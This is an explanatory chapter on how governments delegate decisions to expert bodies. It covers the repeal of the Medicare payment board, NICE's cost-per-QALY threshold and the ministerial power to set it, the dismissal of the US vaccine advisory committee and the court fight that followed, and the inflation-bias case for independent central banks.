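Defenders of the board argued that Congress can't hold down Medicare spending because it gives in to the people Medicare pays. Axios' *Congress keeps undoing its own efforts to control health care costs* (2018) described the board's repeal as the latest of several bipartisan retreats from cost control. The best example involved an older formula that cut doctors' fees automatically when spending grew too fast. Congress blocked every cut under it from 2003 on and scrapped it in 2015. Critics concluded from the same history that automatic cuts don't keep lobbyists or Congress out of the decision. Both sides could be right, since Congress may need a restraint but be unwilling to keep one.

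The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Independent Payment Advisory Board Will Help Reduce Health Costs* called the board a backstop because other parts of the Act would probably produce most or all of the needed savings. It denied that the board would take over Congress's role or limit patients' access to care.

The Ways and Means Committee's Republican majority objected that unelected officials could meet in private and cut Medicare without court review. The law forbade rationing but never defined it, so the board could have lowered the payment for a treatment until nobody would provide it. The committee's Democrats replied that the law protected patients' benefits and that Congress could rewrite any proposal.

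Broad rationing was unlikely because the projected cuts were small. The chief actuary, who expected larger savings than the budget office did, projected cuts of $24 billion from 2015 to 2019, or about 0.6 percent of Medicare spending. Average spending per patient would still have risen. But the board could have concentrated its cuts on one treatment or specialty, and the ban on rationing might not have protected the patients who needed that care. The anesthesiologists' society, ASA (2018), objected that physicians would bear a disproportionate share of the cuts while hospitals were exempt.

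The criticism that the board could do little except cut prices is more persuasive. Medicare's costs depend on the number of treatments patients receive as well as the price of each. Even if hospitals had caused the growth in costs, the board would have had to cut payments to doctors and insurers instead. It could recommend better ways of organizing care, but these often take years to save money, and each proposal had to produce its savings in a single year. These limits left the board little room to use the expertise that was supposed to justify it.

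President Obama's deficit commission proposed in 2010 to end the exemptions and let the board recommend changes to benefits and what patients pay. This would have answered the complaint about price cuts but strengthened the one about rationing. Congress had barred the board from recommending such changes because it wanted to protect patients, but critics still said the board threatened them.

### Why the board was easy to abolish

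The board's opponents were organized before it existed. KFF's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) lists letters against it from January 2010, two months before the Act passed, and repeal bills from later that year. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes almost universal opposition from medical and health care groups. Taxpayers and future patients stood to gain from the board but had no comparable lobby.

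The trigger made this imbalance worse. Once a base closure list appears, most members of Congress learn that their own bases are safe. The Medicare board never published a list, so every provider it might cut had reason to fear being on one, and a new list could follow in a later year. The board also had no savings to point to. Because it had no members, nobody could argue for it or write the yearly reports that could have earned it a reputation before it had to cut anything.

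The board also lacked bipartisan support. The Affordable Care Act had passed without any Republican votes, and Republicans attacked the board as part of the law. Some Democrats also disliked it because it took power from Congress. Richard Neal, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed the board in 2010. In 2017, as the senior Democrat on Ways and Means, he voted against repealing it, but he wrote mainly that there was no urgent need to act. The entrenchment clauses did not prevent the board's repeal, and they gave critics more evidence that it was unaccountable.

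Slow growth in Medicare spending may have contributed to the board's abolition as much as any flaw in its design. No cuts were imminent in 2018, so Congress could please providers by abolishing the board without raising Medicare spending that year. Faster growth would have made the board more useful, but it would also have led to cuts and given providers more reason to fight the board. Congress also abolished the formula for doctors' fees, which did call for cuts year after year.

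## NICE recommendations that the NHS must fund

Since 1999 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has judged whether new treatments, most of them drugs, are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Congress barred the Medicare board from making this kind of choice. If NICE recommends a treatment in a technology appraisal, the NHS in England must make funding available for it, normally within three months of the final guidance, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). The advice of certain American panels similarly obliges insurers to pay for care.

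NICE's other advice has less force. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025) says the NHS should "take full account" of it when designing services. The NHS can therefore be legally required to fund a new cancer drug but not a physiotherapy service recommended in a NICE guideline.

An appraisal begins when the health secretary refers a treatment to NICE. NICE staff decide which patients the appraisal will cover and which existing treatment to compare the new one with. The manufacturer submits its evidence and a model of lifetime costs and benefits, and outside academics check both. A committee that includes clinicians, economists and lay members then hears from patients and specialists. If the committee leans toward refusal, NICE publishes a draft for comment, and the manufacturer often offers a lower, confidential price. The manufacturer and patient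 groups can appeal against the committee's conclusion before NICE issues final guidance. The initial assessment of a drug takes about a year, and pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines* (2026) describes a trial that aims to cut this to six months.

NICE recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year. The prospect of a refusal brings prices down, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that NICE is lenient.

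### The price of a healthy year

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and two years at half of full health also count as one. The weights for different states of health come from surveys that ask members of the public how good or bad each would be. To judge value for money, NICE calculates the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra QALYs it produces.

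Suppose a drug extends patients' remaining lives from two years to three and makes those years somewhat better. The figures here are invented and leave out the discount NICE applies to future costs and benefits.

| Per patient | Existing care | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Quality of each year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| QALYs | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost | £8,000 | £34,400 | £26,400 |

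The ICER is £26,400 divided by 0.8, or £33,000 per QALY. The drug fails if NICE's limit is £30,000 and passes if it is £35,000. At the £30,000 limit, the manufacturer could still win approval by cutting the cost by £2,400 per patient. At the £35,000 limit, it could charge £1,600 more per patient and still win approval.

NICE formally adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004. The department says the range reflected the committees' past decisions and was a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. The range is flexible, and committees accept higher figures for some severe diseases. A separate program for drugs that treat ultra-rare diseases uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000.

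Whether the NHS must fund a drug can therefore depend on which NICE program evaluates it. An 11-year-old girl with phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder, went to court after NICE sent the drug Kuvan through the standard procedure. She argued that Kuvan met every criterion for the ultra-rare program. She lost in the High Court and again in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judges considered only whether NICE's choice of procedure was lawful and left the drug's merits to NICE.

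### Care that gives way

The NHS has a limited budget, so money that the law reserves for a new drug has to come from other NHS spending. Economists call the health lost this way the opportunity cost. Nobody can identify the patients affected, who wait longer for an operation or never see a nurse who might have caught an illness early.

In 2015 Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, and colleagues published an estimate of this cost. They compared 152 local health authorities in England, which had different budgets and divided them differently among diseases such as cancer and heart disease. Places with sicker populations tend to spend more, so the researchers used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of spending on deaths. They converted the deaths avoided into QALYs. Their central estimate was that the NHS gained one QALY for every additional £12,936 it spent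 in 2008, and they estimated an 89 percent chance that the true figure was below £20,000.

The estimate depends on some strong assumptions. Death rates show little about the benefits of spending on mental health or arthritis, so the researchers had to infer them from diseases with better data. Economists at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organization founded by the drug industry, objected to several of these steps. Later research has nonetheless produced broadly similar figures, and the health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its own impact assessments.

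Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, used that figure to assess 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They took costs and QALYs from 339 appraisals and estimated the number of patients from sales data. About 19.8 million patients received the drugs, which produced 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an additional £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money spent on existing services would have produced about 5 million QALYs. On this estimate, NICE's recommendations led to a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs across the population.

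Drugs for infections produced a net gain in QALYs, while cancer drugs produced a net loss of 870,000. The median ICER rose from £21,545 in the earliest appraisals to £28,555 in those from 2015 to 2020, close to the top of NICE's range. Manufacturers probably set their prices with the top of that range in mind. If so, they keep much of the value of a new drug while its patent lasts.

The result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. Dividing £75.1 billion by 3.75 million gives an average of about £20,000 per QALY, so the drugs did harm overall only if existing care produces a QALY for less than that. When Naci and colleagues assumed £30,000 instead, the net effect became positive. They left out rebates that manufacturers paid to the government, which they thought too small in that period to matter much. In its reply, *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, the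 Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) stresses the rebates and argues that access to the right medicines is part of repairing the NHS. Cheaper generics will make some of the drugs better value after 2020, although accounting for price cuts so far barely changed the result. NICE refused to release some of the confidential data, so outsiders can't fully check the figures.

If the estimate is roughly right, the funding duty caused part of the harm. Without it, local managers could have declined a drug that cost £30,000 per QALY and kept a service that cost £10,000 per QALY. But before NICE existed, managers made such choices separately, and patients in one district could get a drug that the next district refused to fund. The duty ended much of this "postcode" rationing, but it also protected new drugs from competition with other NHS spending.

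The NHS has sometimes found ways to limit the duty. According to HSJ, a health service magazine, NHS England capped new hepatitis C drugs at around 10,000 courses in 2016–17, although NICE had approved them. A patients' charity challenged the cap, but a judge refused its application. NICE can also give the NHS more time to introduce a drug that would strain its budget. It recommended the weight-loss drug tirzepatide in December 2024 but gave the NHS up to 12 years to offer it to everyone eligible.

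### Political ways around a refusal

Ministers have mostly intervened to make the NHS pay for more drugs. In 2002 NICE rejected beta interferon for multiple sclerosis, and the health department arranged for the NHS to provide it anyway, under a scheme that was supposed to lower the price if patients did worse than expected. NICE has also relaxed its own rules under pressure. In 2009, after protests over its draft rejection of several kidney cancer drugs, it began allowing drugs that extend the lives of dying patients to cost up to about £50,000 per QALY. Naci and colleagues point out that surveys of the public have found no support for valuing these patients' health gains more highly than other patients'.

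The Cancer Drugs Fund was the largest scheme that bypassed NICE. The Conservatives promised it in their 2010 election campaign, and from 2011 it paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised. Its initial budget was £200 million a year, and spending reached £416 million in 2014–15. Manufacturers had less reason to offer NICE a low price, since the fund might pay for a drug that NICE had rejected. Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) looked at 47 uses of drugs on the fund's list and found evidence of longer survival for only 18, with a median gain of about three months. The fund had cost about £1.27 billion by March 2016. At £15,000 per QALY, that money could have produced some 85,000 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS.

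The government reformed the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2016, returning control to the experts more than five years after the fund was created. NICE now decides which drugs enter, and the fund pays for promising ones temporarily while researchers collect better evidence for a second appraisal.

These exceptions all favored patients who could name the drug they wanted. The patients who lost care to pay for those drugs did not know they were affected, so they could not campaign. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2024) said that almost all lobbying over NICE's threshold is for raising it. The funding duty may have lasted partly because a positive NICE recommendation benefits organized manufacturers and patients, whereas the Medicare board would have taken money from organized providers.

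### The trade deal and the new threshold

On December 1, 2025, the British government announced a deal with the United States that promised zero tariffs on British drug exports for at least three years. In return, Britain would spend about 25 percent more on new medicines and raise NICE's threshold range to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. It also agreed to limit the rebates that manufacturers pay when NHS spending on branded drugs grows too fast. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* notes that manufacturers had been threatening to withdraw investment from Britain.

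Ministers had promised to change the threshold, but only NICE's board had the power to do so. The board had to base its decision on health and social care, so it could not use tariffs as a reason. On December 9 the government opened a consultation on giving the health secretary power to direct NICE to use a particular threshold. By then NICE (2025) had said it would pause any appraisal of a drug that failed under the old range but might pass under the new one.

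The consultation ran for five weeks and drew 203 complete responses. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), 57 percent disagreed with the proposal that ministers' power should cover only the standard threshold. They included both people who wanted ministers to have no power at all and companies that wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. A clearer majority, 76 percent, opposed letting NICE change its procedures without consultation when a minister's direction made the change necessary. The government adopted both proposals.

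The new regulations took effect on March 24, 2026, under a procedure that gives a minister's decision default force. Such regulations become law when the minister signs them and stay in force unless either House votes to annul them within a set period, usually 40 days. A Lords committee complained on March 17 that the government had not explained its policy well enough, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). On April 15 the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which is drawn from both Houses, reported an unusual or unexpected use of the power Parliament had given ministers. The joint committee rarely makes that criticism, and its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* records four such findings in a session when it examined 1,324 instruments.

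Neither report stopped the regulations. UK Parliament's *EDM (Early Day Motion) 3139* (2026) shows that 38 MPs signed a motion to annul them, but the objection period ended on April 27 without a vote, and the motion lapsed two days later when the parliamentary session ended. In June, opponents tabled another motion, which gathered 18 signatures. A similar default protects American sentencing amendments, but here it helped a minister take a power from an expert body.

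### Estimates of the cost

NICE expects the higher range to let it recommend three to five more drugs a year. The range also lets manufacturers charge more for drugs that would have passed anyway. In the example above, the manufacturer could add up to £28,000 per patient to the cost of existing care, rather than £24,000. Claxton told The Pharmaceutical Journal that raising the upper limit would eventually cost the NHS around £5 billion a year, not counting lost rebates. Official forecasts showed spending on branded medicines rising by £3.3 billion between 2025–26 and 2028–29. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, suggested that the cost would be closer to £1 billion.

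Estimates of the harm vary even more. According to BMJ Group, an analysis in The BMJ estimated that the whole deal would cost about £45 billion by 2036 and projected 229,000 additional deaths if the government provides no extra money. Walker reports in *BMJ paper examines projected impact of UK–US pharmaceuticals agreement* that the government disputes the financial projection. The projection of deaths rests on the same kind of evidence as the £15,000 estimate and assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to ordinary NHS care. If tariffs had shrunk the economy and the health budget with it, some of that care might have been lost anyway.

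The benefits are easier to see. In November 2026 the ABPI published early data suggesting that 15,000 patients a year could gain from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate comes from the industry that sells the drugs, and it does not count the patients who lose other care.

Opposition continued after the regulations took effect. In May, campaigners began a legal challenge, which Dearden (2026) announced in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*. In September, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to investigate the deal, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026).

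### Who should set the value

The government argues that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. On this view, elected ministers should set the threshold and NICE should apply it to each drug. Similarly, politicians often choose the inflation target and leave the central bank to set the interest rate. The law still forbids ministers from telling NICE what to conclude about a particular treatment.

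The threshold's history supports the government. NICE's old range had no empirical basis, so an unelected board was already making a value judgment, and it could not consider jobs or trade. NICE did not resist, and Samantha Roberts, its chief executive in December 2025, said it was right for the government to decide the level of health spending.

But the Treasury sets the level of health spending, and the threshold only helps determine who benefits from it. If the aim is to get the most health from a fixed budget, the threshold should equal what the NHS pays for a QALY at the margin. That is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Ministers may want to pay more to support an industry or help the severely ill, and how much more is a political choice. If the NHS pays £15,000 per QALY elsewhere, other patients lose about 2.3 QALYs for each one provided by a drug that just meets a £35,000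 threshold.

The new arrangement leaves ministers to estimate the marginal cost of a QALY and to decide how much more than that the NHS should pay. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* accepts that elected politicians should arguably set the threshold, but objects that there is no transparent procedure for giving them evidence, and asks whether the new range was based on any. The government has promised only to "engage as appropriate" with interested parties before using the power again. It could have asked experts to publish an estimate of the marginal cost and required ministers to explain any higher figure, as the law does for carbon budgets.

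Critics of the power also fear that ministers will yield to manufacturers or foreign governments. The fear is reasonable, because the threshold rose as part of a trade negotiation. Bangor University (2026) reports that Jonathan Benger, who succeeded Roberts, warned that further increases would bring diminishing returns and said there were better ways to support investment in the life sciences. But a general threshold offers some protection against favoritism, because a minister who raises it to help one drug has to pay more for many others. The Cancer Drugs Fund, by contrast, let politicians favor one disease.

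Setting the value is also hard to separate from applying it. Some companies asked for ministers to control the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than an immediate one. NICE normally uses 3.5 percent a year, so a QALY gained 20 years from now counts as about 0.50. At 1.5 percent it would count as about 0.74, which for some drugs would matter far more than an extra £5,000 on the threshold. The government refused and left the rate to NICE, although how much future benefits should count is partly a moral question.

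In 2026 NICE changed how it measures quality of life, adopting a more detailed questionnaire and new weights from a survey of the public. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on the ABPI's behalf that the change could restrict access to drugs that improve patients' lives without extending them. The new weights could therefore lead NICE to reject a drug that would otherwise have passed because ministers raised the threshold.

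## Control of appointments to US vaccine and preventive care panels

NICE's recommendations bind a public health service, whereas in the United States the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health insurers to cover the preventive care that certain expert panels recommend, at no charge to the patient. One is the Preventive Services Task Force, 16 volunteer experts who assess measures such as cancer screening and drugs that prevent HIV. Another is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which since 1964 has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The health secretary can choose the members of both panels without Senate confirmation, and in 2025 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the entire vaccine committee.

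### From a vote to coverage

The task force gives each service a letter grade. Insurers must cover anything graded A or B, starting at least a year after the recommendation. Lower grades create no duty, so if the task force moved a screening test from B to C, insurers could start charging patients for it.

Vaccine recommendations go through more steps. Work groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and the CDC's director adopts, changes or rejects the result. KFF's *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States* explains that the next step depends on who pays for the vaccine.

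| Who pays | What creates the duty to cover a vaccine | Must the CDC director adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | A committee recommendation for routine use | Yes |
| Medicare drug plans | Any committee recommendation for adults | Yes |
| Traditional Medicaid, for adults | Any committee recommendation for adults | No |
| Vaccines for Children | The committee's own list | No |

Vaccines for Children, which Congress created in 1993, buys vaccines for children who are uninsured, underinsured, eligible for Medicaid, or American Indian or Alaska Native. A CDC notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the government must use the committee's list when it buys these vaccines. The committee's advice is therefore binding for these children, but the CDC's director can set it aside for children with private insurance. A secretary who wants a different list for the program has to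 persuade the committee or replace it.

The committee can also weaken a recommendation without withdrawing it, by leaving the choice to patients and their doctors. HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) quotes CDC guidance that "the default decision should be to vaccinate" for routine vaccines, but that "there is no default" when the choice is left to patients and doctors. Insurers must still cover the vaccine, but the Commonwealth Fund's *New Federal Vaccine Recommendations Introduce Ambiguity and Could Lead to Coverage Headaches* warns of confusion over what patients will have to pay.

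### Kennedy v. Braidwood

Braidwood Management, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to covering HIV prevention drugs in its employees' health plan. It argued that the task force's members held office unlawfully. Under the Constitution, the president must nominate the government's principal officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, whose work a superior supervises. The health secretary had appointed these members. If no superior supervised them, they were principal officers, their appointments were invalid, and insurers had no duty to follow their recommendations.

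The law seemed to support the company, because it requires the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". A federal appeals court agreed with the company that the members were principal officers.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in June 2025. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion found that the secretary controls the task force in two ways. He can dismiss members at will, since the law doesn't say otherwise, and he can review a recommendation and block it before insurers have to comply. On this reading, members are free to reach their own conclusions but can't make them binding on their own. No secretary had ever set up a formal review, but the Court thought it enough that he could create one, as Murphy (2026), the judge in the later vaccine case, observed in *Scheduling Order*. Justice Thomas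 argued in dissent that Congress had meant the task force to be independent and had never given the secretary power to appoint its members.

The ruling preserved free coverage of cancer screening, HIV drugs and many other preventive services, which is why many health groups had wanted the government to win. But the task force's advice can lawfully bind insurers only because the health secretary can dismiss its members and block their advice from taking effect. Ten days after the ruling, Kennedy's department postponed the task force's July meeting.

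Congress could have given the task force real independence by requiring Senate confirmation of its members, as it did for the Sentencing Commission and the Medicare board, but senators could then have left seats empty.

### Replacing the vaccine committee

Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, took office in February 2025. He first bypassed the committee, announcing on social media on May 27 that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. On June 9 he dismissed all 17 of its members.

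He said that conflicts of interest had compromised the committee, although members already had to declare any conflicts and abstain from affected votes. His department also cited the members' overlapping terms, which, without the dismissals, would have prevented the Trump administration from appointing a majority until 2028. Overlapping terms had kept any one administration from quickly choosing the whole committee, but only while secretaries let members finish their terms.

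The new members changed several recommendations over the next six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). They left COVID-19 vaccination to individual decisions and advised against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In December they stopped recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns. The CDC adopted these recommendations. On January 5, 2026, it issued a new childhood schedule with six further changes that its officials had drawn up without the committee. The changes cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to CIDRAP's *HHS asks for expedited appeal of court ruling on US vaccine policy*.

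The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts blocked the January schedule, the new committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* notes that Kennedy had made those appointments in June, September and January. The order left the committee without a quorum two days before its next meeting.

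### The arguments in court

The medical groups argued that Kennedy had ignored the procedures meant to ensure the committee's expertise. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be "fairly balanced", and the committee's own charter called for knowledge of vaccines. Kennedy's department skipped the lengthy screening that officials had given candidates for decades. The groups also argued that the CDC could not lawfully rewrite the childhood vaccine schedule without the committee.

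Murphy found that the groups would probably win on both points. He reviewed each new member's qualifications and called some members "distinctly unqualified". He also blocked members he had not found unqualified, because he thought the whole appointment process was "tainted", YubaNet reported. The groups had standing to sue partly because Kennedy had removed their representatives from the committee's work groups, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

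The government appealed only the order's block on appointments, not its protection of the old schedule. In June, its lawyers argued that choosing advisers is the secretary's job and that courts may review only final decisions (Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). They said an appointment harms nobody because a recommendation has no legal effect until the CDC's director adopts it. They cited *Dalton v. Specter*, in which the Supreme Court would not review the base closure commission's report because only the president's approval gave it effect. They also argued that, if the committee was unbalanced, the judge should have blocked only as many appointments as it took to restore the balance. They said that by examining each member's credentials, he had given other judges a template for vetting advisers across the government.

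The point about adoption is weaker for Vaccines for Children, where the committee's list takes effect without the director's approval. But the medical groups could not easily argue this. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court had remarked that the task force stopped being an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress made its recommendations binding. Murphy asked whether the same was true of the vaccine committee, in which case the balance requirement might no longer apply to it. The groups replied that the committee was still mainly advisory and that its recommendations took effect only when the CDC's director adopted them. The government used this concession in its appeal. There is a gap in the law here, because a panel that gains enough legal force may no longer be required to have a balanced membership.

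The two sides also disagreed about who was to blame for the committee's paralysis. Kennedy said the order had left the committee unable to prepare for the fall flu season. The academy's president, Andrew Racine, replied that the government could restore a lawful committee "at any time". CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* pointed out that the order blocked particular people, so Kennedy could have appointed qualified replacements. It also noted that the government took 44 days to appeal and another 44 to ask the court to hurry.

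The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on October 6. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said judges might block any new appointees too. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to tell what harm the block on appointments was meant to address. Andrew Pincus, who represents the medical groups, said the block protected public health. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

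Barron's doubt seems fair. Murphy had already blocked the new committee's votes, so blocking its members mainly prevented future harm, and a narrower order might have done that. But the government's claim of urgency is less convincing. Kennedy had more than six months before the hearing to appoint a balanced group of specialists through the usual screening, and such a group would have been hard to challenge. In November his department was still accepting nominations, which were due by December 31, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

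### A committee that cannot meet

The old recommendations stay in force while the committee is idle, so insurers must still cover the vaccines on the earlier schedule. They don't have to cover a new vaccine until the committee recommends it and the CDC adopts the recommendation.

The uncertainty extends to clesrovimab, an antibody that protects infants from the respiratory virus RSV. The new committee recommended it in June 2025, and Murphy's order blocked that vote along with the disputed ones. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether any valid recommendation remained. Infants could still get an older antibody, nirsevimab, under a recommendation that predates the dispute. Patients would be worse off if a vaccine with no approved alternative lacked a recommendation. In June the government warned that a new mRNA flu vaccine could not be added to the schedule even if regulators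 licensed it. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said the committee also could not consider an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak.

The delay is hardest to work around for uninsured children. States must cover a medically necessary vaccine for a child on Medicaid even if the committee hasn't recommended it, but only the committee can add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children list, which also covers uninsured children.

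Meanwhile, the health department revised the committee's charter in April to accept a wider range of expertise and put more emphasis on vaccine safety. It then missed a deadline for public notice, so the charter lapsed and the department had to re-establish the committee in May. An executive order directed the committee to update the childhood schedule, which it could not do without a quorum. In August the department asked the public whether to change the categories of recommendation, and in September it revised its COVID-19 guidance for doctors, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*.

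Before the new committee's September 2025 meeting, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, said that until the end of 2026 its members would keep covering every vaccine that was recommended on September 1, 2025 (PBS, *How RFK Jr.'s hand-picked CDC advisory panel voted on COVID vaccines*). This protected patients from the new committee's cuts but does little for vaccines licensed later.

80million's *States Take Action to 'Immunize' Vaccine Access* explains that states can require more than the federal minimum. California tied coverage to the federal recommendations in force in January 2025 and let its health department update them. It also issued joint recommendations with Oregon, Washington and Hawaii. But federal law stops states from regulating employers that insure their own workers, and those employers cover most people with workplace insurance.

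The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, which recommends routine protection against 18 diseases, and more than 12 medical societies endorsed it. Doctors can follow the schedule, but it does not require federal programs to buy the vaccines. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work a "Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace the committee.

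### The value of controlling appointments

The override-cost model from the start of this subject has a term, c, for what a leader loses by openly rejecting advice. Here it also needs a term, a, for what the leader loses by replacing the advisers. The leader can choose the smaller loss, so unwanted advice survives only when following it would harm the leader less than either. If that harm is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and c is 8, 80 percent of unwanted advice should stand when the leader can only reject it. But if the leader can also replace the advisers and a is 2, only 20 percent should stand, and raising c makes no difference.

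A leader can also gain more by replacing advisers than by rejecting their advice. A secretary who rejects a recommendation only stops it, while one who chooses the committee's members can also obtain new recommendations with the same legal force. Before Congress linked coverage to the vaccine committee's votes, controlling the committee brought influence over doctors. Control now also affects what Medicaid, private insurers and a national children's program pay for.

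Giving a committee's advice legal force doesn't make a purge inevitable. The children's program had relied on the vaccine committee since 1993 and private coverage since 2010, and no secretary before Kennedy had dismissed all the members. Two administrations dismissed the EPA's entire clean air committee, even though its advice has less legal force. For years, politicians' restraint probably protected the vaccine committee more than any rule did.

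Congress could make advisers harder to replace by barring dismissal without a stated cause. But *Braidwood* upheld the task force partly because the secretary can dismiss its members at will, so this protection would weaken the argument for letting him appoint them without Senate confirmation. The fair balance requirement avoids that problem because it limits whom a secretary may appoint without restricting dismissals. The First Circuit could decide whether courts can enforce the requirement against individual appointments.

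## Independent central banks

An American president can't lawfully dismiss the people who set interest rates all in one day, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. A central bank issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate, which affects borrowing, spending and inflation. If the bank is independent, its officials choose the rate and elected leaders have no routine way to reject their choice. This is full delegation, the strongest degree of legal force. Many countries adopted it in the 1990s, largely because of an economic argument about temptation.

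### The inflation-bias model

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation is higher than they expected, real wages fall, so firms hire more people and output rises. If inflation matches what they expected, output stays at its normal level.

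The government dislikes inflation but would like output to be above normal. Its loss, which it tries to keep small, is

π² + b(π − πᵉ − k)²,

where π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, k is the gain in output the government wants, and b is the weight it puts on output. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by one point.

Once wages are set, expectations can't change, and the government chooses the inflation rate that minimizes its loss:

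π = b(πᵉ + k) / (1 + b).

Suppose b = 0.5, k = 4 percent and the public expects no inflation. If the government keeps its promise of zero inflation, its loss is 8. If it breaks the promise and chooses 1.33 percent, its loss is only 5.33, so it breaks the promise. But the public can work this out and won't expect zero. Expectations settle only where the government has no reason to depart from them, which means π = πᵉ. Putting that into the formula gives π = bk, or 2 percent. Because the public expects this inflation, output gains nothing, and the government's loss is 12. Its loss would have been only 8 if it had been unable to break its promise.

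As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed that the government hand the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who cares less about output than the public does. If the banker's weight on output, b, is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4 percent. The public's loss, calculated with its b of 0.5, falls from 12 to 8.16.

A central banker who cared nothing about output would reduce inflation to zero but do nothing about a recession. Suppose that after wages are set, a shock raises or lowers output by 3 points, with equal odds. A policymaker then uses inflation to offset a share b/(1 + b) of the shock.

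| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of shock offset | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (b = 0.5) | 2% | 33% | 15.0 |
| Conservative banker (b = 0.1) | 0.4% | 9% | 12.0 |
| Banker who ignores output (b = 0) | 0% | 0% | 12.5 |

The best central banker gives more weight to controlling inflation than the public does, but still gives some weight to other goals. Lohmann's 1992 model improves on this arrangement by letting the government override the banker when a shock is extreme, with a penalty for doing so.

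Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that central bankers don't behave as the model assumes. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he wrote that he and his colleagues had aimed for normal output and no more. If so, k is zero and the inflation bias disappears, however much the banker cares about jobs. This is a good objection to Rogoff's remedy but a weaker one to delegation, because politicians may still want more output than the economy can sustain. White House tapes record President Nixon pressing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election.

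Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that a government tempted to create surprise inflation is also tempted to take back control of the central bank. Delegating monetary policy helps only if taking back control is harder than changing an interest rate.

### How governments delegate

In 1994, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between two kinds of central bank independence. Goal independence lets a bank choose its aims, and instrument independence lets it choose how to pursue them, usually by setting an interest rate.

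The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The chancellor sets the inflation target, now 2 percent, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates. Ministers now set NICE's threshold in much the same way. The Fed has some goal independence as well. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 percent inflation, and it judges how to trade inflation against jobs. The European Central Bank also chose its own definition of the price stability that the EU treaties require. Congress can change the Fed's goals with an ordinary law, but changing the treaties takes the agreement of every member state.

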